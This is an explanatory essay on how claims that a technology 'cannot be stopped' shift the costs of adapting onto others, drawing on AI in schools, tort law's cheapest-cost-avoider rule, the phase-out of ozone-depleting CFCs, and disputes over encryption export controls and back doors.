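# "It cannot be stopped": how technology firms' claims of inevitability move the cost of adapting onto others

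## The claim that a technology cannot be stopped, and the costs of adapting to it

People who build or sell a new technology often argue that nobody can stop it from spreading, so everyone else must adjust. They have made this argument about chemicals, music files, face recognition and artificial intelligence (AI). By early 2023, several large American school districts, including New York City and Los Angeles, had banned ChatGPT, a program that writes essays and answers questions on request. Many teachers expected a wave of cheating. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, responded that "generative text is something we all need to adapt to", Gizmodo reported. He added that schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested in mathematics. In February 2026, he was still telling schools to rethink how they teach and evaluate, according to Business Today (2026).

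The argument is that a technology will spread whatever anyone does, so the people it affects must adapt. The first half is an inevitability claim, a statement that nobody can prevent or change a technology, its spread or its present form. In *The sound of inevitability*, the blogger Tom Renner wrote that once people in a debate accept such a claim, they stop asking "is this the future you want?" and start asking how to adapt, and anyone who doubts the forecast seems to be ignoring reality. He calls this "inevitabilism", a word he took from Shoshana Zuboff, who writes about the business of collecting personal data.

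### Four claims that pass for one

Someone who says a technology cannot be stopped may mean any of four things. Each can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

One version of the inevitability claim is that somebody will invent the technology, so a laboratory that holds back only hands the discovery to a rival. There is a good deal of historical support for this, but the claim covers only whether a technology will exist, not whether it will be widely used. British and French engineers built a supersonic airliner, Concorde, which carried passengers for 27 years, but supersonic travel never became ordinary.

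The claim that determined users will get a technology even when it is illegal, inconvenient or blocked is nearly always true of software, because copies cost almost nothing and cross borders easily. But it does not establish how many such users there are. Anyone can learn to distil spirits at home, for example, yet most drinkers buy taxed bottles from shops.

The claim that most people will use a technology is a forecast about price, convenience and default settings, because ordinary people take what is easy, legal or already switched on. The forecaster's own firm may control several of these. Roy Lee founded Cluely, a tool that began by helping people cheat in coding interviews and now, in the company's words, covers "literally everything". When he announced $5.3 million in funding, Fortune reported, he wrote that whenever technology makes people smarter "the world panics. then it adapts.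 then it forgets". He also told TechRadar, for its review *This cheating app teaches all the wrong lessons about AI*, that every technology in history had spread through hesitation and then mass adoption. The review does not dispute the pattern, but it points out that schools banned calculators from class unless teachers allowed them. The calculator, a favourite example of both Altman and Lee, therefore reached almost everybody while teachers went on restricting it where it would have spoiled the lesson.

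A firm may claim that it cannot offer a technology differently, because no version exists with, say, an age check or a slower rate of sharing, or because such a version would be worthless. This claim is about engineering and cost, and the person making it usually knows far more about both than the audience does. One can test it by looking for a rival that sells the missing version, or for a country whose law obliged the same firm to sell it. *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) argues that homes have refrigerators with electric motors rather than ones that burn gas because the electric power industry swayed consumers decades ago, not because electricity had to win.

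People often prove one claim and then rely on another. Someone shows that a determined user, such as a clever fifteen-year-old, can get round an age check, and concludes that a check would do nothing about the other pupils in the year. Or they point out that a product already has a hundred million users, and conclude that it could not have been designed differently. An early investor in the face-search company Clearview AI remarked that "you can't ban technology", which could have any of the four meanings.

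### Who should pay is a separate question

Even if all four claims are true of a product, it does not follow that the people it affects must pay to adapt. That conclusion needs a further premise about who ought to bear the cost. In any large city some pipes will burst every winter, whatever anyone does, but nobody infers that a family whose ceiling is damaged by a burst pipe upstairs must pay for the repair.

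Defenders of a technology can give reasons why the people affected should bear the costs of adapting to it. They may say that those people can adjust more cheaply than the firm can, that the product does so much good that its costs should stay with whoever they fall on, or that a firm that had to answer for every misuse would never have released anything useful. Any of these may be right in a given case, but each is a claim about fairness or cost that needs its own evidence, and the prediction that the technology cannot be stopped does not provide it.

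The costs in question make up the adaptation burden: the money, work, risk and leftover harm that fall on those who must adjust. For a school facing a program that writes essays, it includes at least these kinds:

- Detecting: software licences, and teachers' hours spent reading for signs of machine prose.
- Policing: hearings, appeals, and the damage to a pupil whom a teacher accuses wrongly.
- Redesigning work: new examinations, more supervised writing, spoken tests.
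- Repairing harm: teaching again what pupils did not learn the first time.
- Bearing what is left: pupils who never catch up, and certificates that employers trust less.

It is easy to overlook the last kind of cost because no one is billed for it, and to underestimate the second because part of it falls on people who never used the technology.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The law of accidents deals with the same problem. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranked *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by Guido Calabresi of Yale, above every other work of the past fifty years on the theory of tort, the branch of law that decides when one person must compensate another for a harm. Calabresi argued that because the law cannot abolish accidents, it should try to make their total cost as small as possible. Motoring, for example, will kill people as long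 as it continues. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, divides the total cost into three parts: the injuries together with the cost of avoiding them, the cost of spreading the losses, and the cost of running the courts.

Calabresi proposed placing the cost on the cheapest cost avoider. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* puts the idea simply for law students: whoever can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply should pay to do so. In ordinary negligence law, by contrast, a judge compares the costs after the fact. Under a 1947 formula, a defendant was careless if the precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested that the court ask an easier question, namely which party was in the best position to compare the two costs and act on the answer. The court would then make that party bear the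 loss and leave the comparison to it.

A Venetian court used this reasoning in 2003. A girl had fallen against the glass wall of her school gymnasium during an exercise, and her parents sued the education ministry. The school had fitted unbreakable glass only after the accident. The judge found the ministry negligent on ordinary grounds, but added that the outcome was also the efficient one, because the loss fell on the party best placed to control the risk. The girl could hardly have taken a precaution, except perhaps by giving up gymnastics. Children will always fall in gymnasiums, but that did not justify using breakable glass.

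In a hypothetical case, a firm sells a product that pupils misuse, and a thousand schools each spend $10,000 a year dealing with it, or $10 million in all. The firm could change the product to remove 30% of the harm, and the schools' spending would fall in proportion, by $3 million a year. The other 70% of the harm would come from pupils who get round the change.

| | Firm spends | Schools spend | Total |
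|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the product | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Change costs $2 million a year | $2 million | $7 million | $9 million |
| Change costs $4 million a year | $4 million | $7 million | $11 million |

The change is worth making at $2 million but not at $4 million, and it does not stop the misuse in either case. A spokesman who said "pupils will always find a way" would be right about most of the harm, but his remark would not help decide which row of the table is best or whether the misuse is worth limiting.

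The example also shows why the worthwhile change may never happen. The firm bears none of the $10 million, so it has no reason to spend $2 million on the change. Each school would save only $3,000, so 667 schools would have to split the $2 million before their savings covered it. If the law made the firm pay for all the harm, the firm would make the change at $2 million, because its total cost would drop from $10 million to $9 million, and would refuse it at $4 million. Calabresi's rule is attractive because the party that pays has its own reason to weigh the costs correctly.

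The same arithmetic can favour the firm. If the $2 million change also made the product worse for honest users, a loss worth $1.5 million to them, it would cost $3.5 million in all and would not be worth making. Or if each school could remove the same 30% of the harm by rewriting one examination for $500, half a million dollars in all, the schools would be the cheapest avoiders. Whether they should also pay is partly a question of justice, and Calabresi, as Pardolesi and Tassone stress, wanted courts to weigh welfare together with fairness, not in place of it. In real disputes hardly anyone knows these numbers in advance, but the firm often has the best estimates, which is a reason to ask for them.

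### A short history of the idea

The American sociologist William Ogburn turned the idea of adjustment into an academic theory in 1922. He distinguished material culture (tools, machines and buildings) from the laws and customs people use to manage it. He argued that machines change first and that laws and customs follow after a delay, which he called cultural lag.

Ogburn's longest example was the industrial accident. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and a rule that let a worker sue a careless employer worked well enough. Machinery caused many more injuries. Employers meanwhile gained strong defences in court. They could argue that the worker had accepted the risk, that he had been careless himself, or that a fellow worker was to blame. Of 902 injured workers in one New York study, 44% received nothing. Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, but American states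 passed lasting compensation laws only after 1910, and Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

In Ogburn's own case, workers had been adapting all along, losing wages and sometimes limbs, and the reform that closed the gap made their employers pay instead. That supports a different lesson from the one readers usually take from him, that society must hurry to catch up with its machines. After the reform, employers took more interest in safety. Accidents in a group of iron and steel plants became about half as frequent between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn did not credit the new laws with all of the drop. The sociologist C. Wright Mills later complained that talk of "lag" disguises a judgment about what ought to change as an observation about timing. Ogburn at least said openly that he thought it unjust for workers to bear all the cost.

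The promoters of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair used the slogan "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Century of Progress Exposition*, which calls it the fair's "unofficial motto", and University of Illinois Press' *The 1933 Chicago World's Fair* both give this wording, and *World's Fairs 1933-1939* places it in the official guidebook. Chicago Public Library's *Century of Progress Records* gives the ending as "Man Adapts", but "Conforms" is better attested. The fair took up science as its theme after Chicago physicians and scientists suggested it, partly in the hope of restoring public trust after the chemical weapons of the First World War. The slogan was advertising at a fair where nearly two dozen corporations built pavilions and which nearly 40 million people visited.

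A claim that a technology cannot be stopped can be false when someone makes it and true ten years later. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way people can shape a large system while it is young, but find it slow and expensive to steer once factories, careers, laws and habits have grown up around it. The political theorist Langdon Winner similarly observed in 1980 that people have the widest choice when they first introduce a technology, and lose much of that freedom once they have committed money, equipment and habit to it. Both accounts imply that the claim does most damage early, when it can persuade people not to use the choice they still have. The columnist in MIT Technology Review called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who believe they cannot escape a trend see no reason to resist it.

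L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and culture, recalls in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* that in 2012 he coined the mocking term "Borg Complex" for the condition of people who "explicitly assert or implicitly assume that resistance to technology is futile". The Borg are the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. The symptoms he lists include using "Luddite" as a slur and citing past panics only to dismiss present worries. More recently he has noticed that some firms and institutions that profess certainty about AI also work hard to impose it, by adding it to software unasked or requiring it for graduation, which he calls "manufactured inevitability". These efforts cast doubt on the professed certainty, because people seldom need to mandate what would happen anyway. His list describes only rhetoric, though,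 and a person who shows every symptom may still be right about the technology.

### The case for the claim

The best evidence that technologies arrive whether or not any one person wants them is that several people have often invented the same thing at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both devised calculus. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas collected about 150 such cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 in 1961, according to an article that (Roughly) Daily quotes. The law professor Mark Lemley went further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, arguing from surveys of hundreds of significant technologies that almost every one was invented at nearly the same time by two or more teams working independently.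 In The Technium's *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and longtime editor at *Wired*, added that some trends, such as the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, hold their course despite attempts to shift them, and that ancient peoples on separate continents developed their tools in roughly the same order.

*A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), published by the patent trade site IPWatchdog, disputes Lemley's history and maintains that none of the examples it checked, including Edison's, was a near-simultaneous invention. Lists of simultaneous inventions also can't show how common they are, since nobody lists the inventions that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy reviewed attempts to measure the rate in *How common is independent discovery?* and concluded that independent discovery is fairly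 common for ideas that turn out to be important and much rarer for the rest. (Roughly) Daily puts his tentative figures at 2 to 3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries and about 8% for the chance that someone reinvents a given invention within a decade. Low rates do not refute the invention claim, because the first inventor may have forestalled the second; as Ogburn noted, nobody has cause to invent a well-known thing again. The essay *Are technologies inevitable* offers a reason for doubt that does not depend on counting: people have explored only a small part of the range of possible technologies, and some designs won an early lead by accident and then kept it. On balance, the invention claim looks sound for important, broadly defined things, like the telephone, but weak for the particular form in which people come to use them.

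Failed bans are the other main support for the claim that technology cannot be stopped. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, Kelly reported finding about 40 bans by a nation, a culture or a religious group in the past thousand years. Japan's shoguns outlawed the gun for a century and Ming China banned ocean-going ships for three centuries, but few bans lasted so long, and recent ones have been short. Kelly concluded that bans are "in effect postponements", because technology that one country forbids thrives in another and returns. Some of the bans on his list deserved to fail, such as those on vaccines and blood transfusions.

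Kelly's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. His chart of how long bans last includes only bans that have ended, so it leaves out any ban that began in 1990 and still holds, and the recent bans it does include are bound to look brief. He concedes that whether bans work while they last is a much harder question. He also counts total bans, whereas most proposals to limit a technology are milder, such as a tax, a default setting or a duty to check ages. Delay can also be worthwhile. In the school example, each year's delay would save the schools up to $10 million, and Kelly allows that someone might find a better product in the meantime.

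A claim that a technology is inevitable may be right, wrong, or right about something other than the matter in dispute, and one has to look at cases to tell. The same questions apply to a refrigerant gas, a music-sharing program or a plan to build machines more capable than people. What did someone call unstoppable: the invention, its use by determined people, its widespread use, or one firm's way of offering it? Who said so, and what did they stand to gain or lose? Did they turn out to be right when somebody tried to limit it anyway? Who paid to adjust, and who suffered harm that nobody repaired?

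## Ozone-depleting chemicals: limiting production instead of telling people to wear hats

The dispute over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is old enough that we can check each side's predictions. Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poisoned people when they leaked. In 1928, a team of General Motors chemists under Thomas Midgley found that CFCs, compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, cooled well and did not catch fire or poison people. The chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon. By the early 1970s, manufacturers were also using them in car air conditioners, plastic foam and spray cans. Electronics firms later used them to clean circuit boards.

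In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on where all this gas ended up. Their argument has four steps:

1. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. CFC-11, used in foam, lasts about 50 years, and CFC-12, used in refrigerators, about 100.
2. Winds therefore carry them up to the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the planet's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule.
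3. Strong ultraviolet light there knocks chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules.
4. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The product then meets a loose oxygen atom and lets the chlorine go (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The chlorine comes out of the last reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops and plankton. The gases last for decades, so nobody could undo the effects of a delay. Gas from a spray can emptied in 1980 would still be destroying ozone in 2030.

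### What the producers said

DuPont made about half of America's CFCs and a quarter of the world's. In 1974, it told Congress that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone, and it repeated the pledge in newspaper advertisements the next year. The producers argued that the theory was unproven, that refrigeration and foam had no adequate substitutes for CFCs, and that early rules would destroy jobs for nothing. A later industry estimate put the value of American equipment that depended on CFCs at about $135 billion.

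The complaint about the science had some merit. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, then cut its estimate to between 5 and 9% in 1982 and to between 2 and 4% in 1984. An honest executive could have read the falling estimates as a reason to wait.

The claim that CFCs had no substitutes was weaker. In 1978, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which had been their largest use, and manufacturers switched to pumps and to hydrocarbon propellants that cost less. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. In the late 1970s, DuPont found alternatives that worked but cost several times as much, and it wound the research down around 1981, when new rules began to look unlikely. In 1986, the company said that substitutes could be ready in about five years, but that neither the market nor regulators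 had given it a reason to commercialise them. The claim had meant that nobody would pay for a substitute while CFCs stayed cheap and legal.

This resembles one kind of inevitability claim, that a firm cannot offer its product differently. In other respects the producers' case was unlike the one Altman made to schools. They said that restriction was premature and would cost too much, not that CFCs would spread whatever governments did. People can settle that argument with evidence, and the promise to stop implied that restriction was possible. The producers came closest to calling restriction futile when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which American producers and users formed in 1980, argued that if the United States acted alone, other countries would make the gas instead. That worry was reasonable, because growth in other uses and other countries soon made up for much of the reduction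 from the spray-can ban.

### Hodel's hats

In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third, far more than any model had predicted. Treaty negotiations, which had made little progress, became serious. By late 1986, the US State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a freeze on CFCs followed by very deep cuts. Other officials in the Reagan administration objected, including Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior.

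On 29 May 1987, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported, based on leaks, that Hodel favoured an alternative to the treaty that he called "personal protection", in which the government would encourage people to wear hats, sunglasses and sunscreen. Hodel denied proposing hats in place of a treaty and said he only wanted the president to see a full range of options before the country committed itself. The discussions were private, so it is hard to know how far he pressed the idea. Environmental groups answered that nobody could put a hat on a soybean or a fish. In June, Reagan approved a negotiating position that kept the large cuts.

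The proposal, whatever its exact form, came from a government official, not a firm. By then DuPont and the Alliance had publicly accepted some international limit on CFCs, though a much milder one than the EPA wanted. The proposal would have put the whole burden of adapting on the public, who would have paid for the sunscreen and suffered the cancers it failed to prevent for as long as CFC emissions continued.

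People living under a thinned ozone layer need advice about sun protection for decades after emissions stop, and Australian health campaigners had been telling people to "Slip! Slop! Slap!" (a shirt, sunscreen, a hat) since 1981. The question was whether such advice could replace a limit on production. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, nearly all from avoided skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the benefit would have been about $1.4 trillion. The benefits would still exceed the cost if each life were valued much lower. Producers and their industrial customers were by far the cheapest cost avoider, meaning they could prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

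### Why limiting production worked

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Countries that joined had to freeze five CFCs at their 1986 level, then cut them to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and to half of it from mid-1998. Governments agreed to this before anyone had proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The results of that year's research flights over Antarctica came out two weeks after the signing.

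The treaty limited both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials could enforce these limits by counting what left a small number of chemical plants and what crossed borders, without tracking individual users. Small users could still evade the limits by buying smuggled CFCs. In the mid-1990s, drivers with old cars wanted cheap refrigerant, and American customs officers in Miami described smuggled CFCs as second only to drugs in value. But the smuggling supplied only a small part of what the legal factories had once sold.

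Substitutes appeared once producers and users expected the rules to hold. In January 1988, AT&T and a small Florida company, Petroferm, announced that a solvent made from citrus peel could clean circuit boards in place of a CFC. By about 1991, DuPont and its British rival ICI were selling a new refrigerant, HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the standard history, Edward Parson gives much of the credit to the expert panels that the treaty set up. Engineers from the industries that used CFCs served on these panels and reported, for each use, whether CFCs could be replaced and how soon. Their firms benefited because they learned from competitors how to solve a problem they now shared.

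The treaty's trade rules dealt with the worry about foreign competition. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting to them, so a country that stayed out to win CFC sales would have lost most of its customers. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these rules made joining worthwhile once enough other countries had joined.

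Poorer countries had a fair objection, because they had put little of the gas into the air and now faced more expensive refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 governments meeting in London created the Multilateral Fund to pay their costs of changing over. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Governments in London also turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. The fund still operates, and in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

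### DuPont's change of position

In September 1986, days after the Alliance had done much the same, DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs, which was far short of a ban. In February 1988, three US senators asked the company to honour its old pledge and stop production. Richard Heckert, the chairman, refused on 4 March, writing that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March, an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere as well as the Antarctic, and that chlorine from human sources was very probably the main cause of the Antarctic hole. On 24 March, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs altogether.

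James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont stood to profit from a ban. CFCs were an old product with thin margins and brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue. The substitutes were harder to make, would sell for more, and suited a firm with a large research budget. A ban would force every customer to buy something new, and DuPont would be among the few able to sell it.

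The profit motive fits DuPont's shift in 1986 better than its decision in the spring of 1988. DuPont refused a ban in writing three weeks before announcing its own, which a company eager for one would hardly have done. It had also let its research lapse for years, and it took a risk on the size of the new market, since many customers turned out to need less refrigerant, or none of DuPont's chemicals at all. The panel's report, the public pledge and the prospect of a lawsuit also gave it reasons to stop. Probably no single motive decided it. But whichever came first, profit still mattered, because DuPont could not have left the business on its own without losing its customers to ICI, and a rule that bound every producer at once made it safe to leave.

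### What happened to the ozone layer

Meg Seki, who heads the Ozone Secretariat, told the November 2026 meeting that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Chlorine leaves the stratosphere slowly, so the ozone layer's recovery lags far behind. Since peaking around 2000, the level of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third relative to the time before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme published in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if policies held. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric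 Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica that enclosed more of the very cold air in which chlorine destroys the most ozone. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 level.

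A better comparison is with a simulated world that never limited CFCs. In 2009, Newman and colleagues modelled a world in which production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. The EPA has estimated that the treaty and its later amendments will spare Americans born between 1890 and 2100 about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it. These figures depend on assumptions about growth and behaviour, and real people might wear hats more often than the model assumes if they had so little ozone to protect them.

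The HFCs that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to reduce them until 2016, at a meeting in Kigali.

### Unreported CFC-11

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, or some 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production. They had noticed that the amount of the gas in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using it, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China raided factories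 and tightened controls, and by 2019 global emissions were back to roughly their level before the rise.

Determined users got round the treaty for several years before they were detected and stopped. The detection was partly luck. Rigby's team could locate the source because monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan happened to lie downwind, and large parts of the world have no such station. At the 2026 meeting, governments discussed building more stations and taking new measures against illegal trade, but agreed on neither. They also faced another unexplained gap, between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists find in the air.

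The larger leak is now legal. The treaty exempts feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would escape and that the use would shrink. Feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026), which reports on a study in *Nature Communications*. That study, *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), estimates that at current rates these emissions will delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

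## Encryption: export controls, back doors and the police

Governments could limit CFCs because only a few factories made them. Encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, is harder to limit because its methods are published mathematics and programs that apply them can be copied for free. For more than thirty years, opponents of controls have argued that governments cannot keep encryption from criminals, so the police must find other ways to work. Technology firms have made this argument, as have cryptographers and civil-liberties groups with nothing to sell. When Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, gave away an encryption program called PGP in 1991, he warned that "if privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy".

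### Who holds the key

A key is a string of 0s and 1s, called bits, and anyone who lacks it can try every possible string. Each extra bit doubles the work. A machine testing a trillion keys a second would take about one second to try every 40-bit key, 20 hours to try every 56-bit key, and some ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, the length now in ordinary use. Encryption is strong when the key is that long and nobody knows a method much faster than guessing. The second condition drew fresh attention in December 2026, with a dispute over weaknesses that AI models had found in some cryptography.

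Most cloud services encrypt their customers' files strongly and keep the keys. That lets them rescue a customer who forgets a password, and it also lets them obey a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' own devices hold the keys. When Anna sends Ben a message, roughly this happens:

1. Each phone creates two linked keys. The private key never leaves the phone, and the public key goes to the provider's server.
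2. Anna's phone combines her private key with Ben's public key to calculate a secret number. Ben's phone combines his private key with Anna's public key and gets the same number. Someone who has only the two public keys cannot feasibly work it out.
3. Anna's phone scrambles the message with a key made from that number, and the server passes on the result.
4. Ben's phone unscrambles it.

Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp also change keys constantly and delete the old ones, so a thief who copies a phone's keys today cannot unlock messages that somebody intercepted last year.

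A provider that receives a warrant can hand over the scrambled text and whatever metadata it keeps, such as who wrote to whom and when, but it has no key to the message. Because it also writes the app, however, it could send out an update that copies messages before scrambling them, or give Anna's phone a police key labelled as Ben's. "We cannot read this" is therefore true of the present design, and the political dispute is mostly about whether a government may order a different one.

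### The Clipper chip and the export rules

In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, had designed for secure telephones. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each keep half of it. At the start of a call, the phone sent a short block of data containing that call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a warrant could record the call, collect the two halves of the chip's key, use them to decrypt the call's key, and listen.

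The scheme was voluntary, and the administration hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that the receiving phone checked the block with a code of only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. A user could generate false blocks until one passed, then make an encrypted call that the police could not decrypt. Few people outside the government bought a Clipper phone, and by 1996 the plan had failed. Customers had no reason to choose a phone with a back door, a deliberate way in for someone other than the user, when they could buy one without it. Because phones without back doors stayed legal, Clipper did not test whether banning them would work.

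The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that until 1996 the US Munitions List included products with keys longer than 40 bits, so firms had to get the same kind of licence as arms exporters to sell them abroad. The controls worked badly against determined users. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years because PGP had spread abroad, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. The rules covered software but not printed books, so in 1997 his company printed the source code of a new version, and volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program.

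The controls had more effect on ordinary users. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with strong encryption at home and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted by the export version in eight days with about 120 computers. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls might have discouraged its makers from improving its security. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) summarises that study and describes how the controls helped Brokat, a German company. Brokat broke into internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within four years had half the European market.

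In late 1996, the administration moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department and allowed exports of 56-bit software from firms that submitted plans for "recovery" features, which would give police a spare key. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. The administration announced a simpler policy on 16 September 1999 and published the regulations on 14 January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The new rules let firms sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a government review, but officials could still examine sales to foreign governments and armies.

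Weak encryption outlasted the export controls that had produced it. In 2015, researchers found that more than a third of the secure web servers they counted as having valid certificates still accepted export-grade encryption, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using it. Ordinary users, who had never heard of the controls, bore that risk for fifteen years.

### What two surveys counted

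American firms argued that the export rules were pointless because foreigners could buy equivalent products elsewhere. Hoffman and colleagues, most of them at George Washington University, tested this in 1999 by searching the web and asking on specialist mailing lists. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, which by then sold PGP. But the report listed the products in an appendix, so sceptics could check them. The university's page for the *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says it arguably helped to change the rules.

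*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey when American and British officials were again asking for back doors. It found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, so anyone could read and copy the code. The counts in both surveys were lower bounds. Few of the 1999 products reappeared in 2016, so suppressing the products in the first survey would have achieved little. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it under other names.

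This evidence is about as good as it gets on determined users, but it shows much less about mass use, because the surveys counted products, not users. One of the 546 products might have had fifty users and another fifty million. Schneier and colleagues note that the most widely used products were American, and that a compulsory back door would catch criminals too careless or lazy to switch. They expected such people to make other mistakes and be "catchable anyway", but a list of products cannot establish that. According to Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spy agency, disputed in 2018 that criminals would simply change services on learning that one had a means of police access.

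Anyone could get PGP free from 1991, yet twenty-five years later hardly anyone encrypted email with it. In April 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users, who did not have to do anything. Strong encryption of private messages became normal when a few companies made it the default. A committee of the US National Research Council had correctly predicted in 1996 that widespread use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run". But it also advised the government to relax the export rules, which helped the prediction come true.

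Governments willing to go further can still reduce mass use of encryption. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found strong domestic controls in only a small number of countries, mostly ones with little respect for human rights. In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the orders of Chinese regulators. A resourceful person in Shanghai can still get Signal, but the app store lets a government limit a technology's use by acting on one company.

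### The argument about safety

Opponents of back doors often argue both that encryption cannot be banned and that a back door cannot be made safe. The second claim is a reason not to order a back door, but a government could still order an unsafe one and get it.

The main statement of the safety argument is *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and thirteen other computer scientists and security specialists, including Blaze and Schneier. They considered "exceptional access", an arrangement that would let the authorities read encrypted data when they have legal permission, and gave three main reasons to expect harm:

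- Good designs delete keys after use. Exceptional access would require somebody to keep a means of unlocking old messages, so one theft could expose years of them.
- Every added feature brings mistakes, and this one would have to work across thousands of products, often in secret, where few outsiders could test it.
- Whoever held the unlocking keys would become a prize target for criminals and foreign spies.

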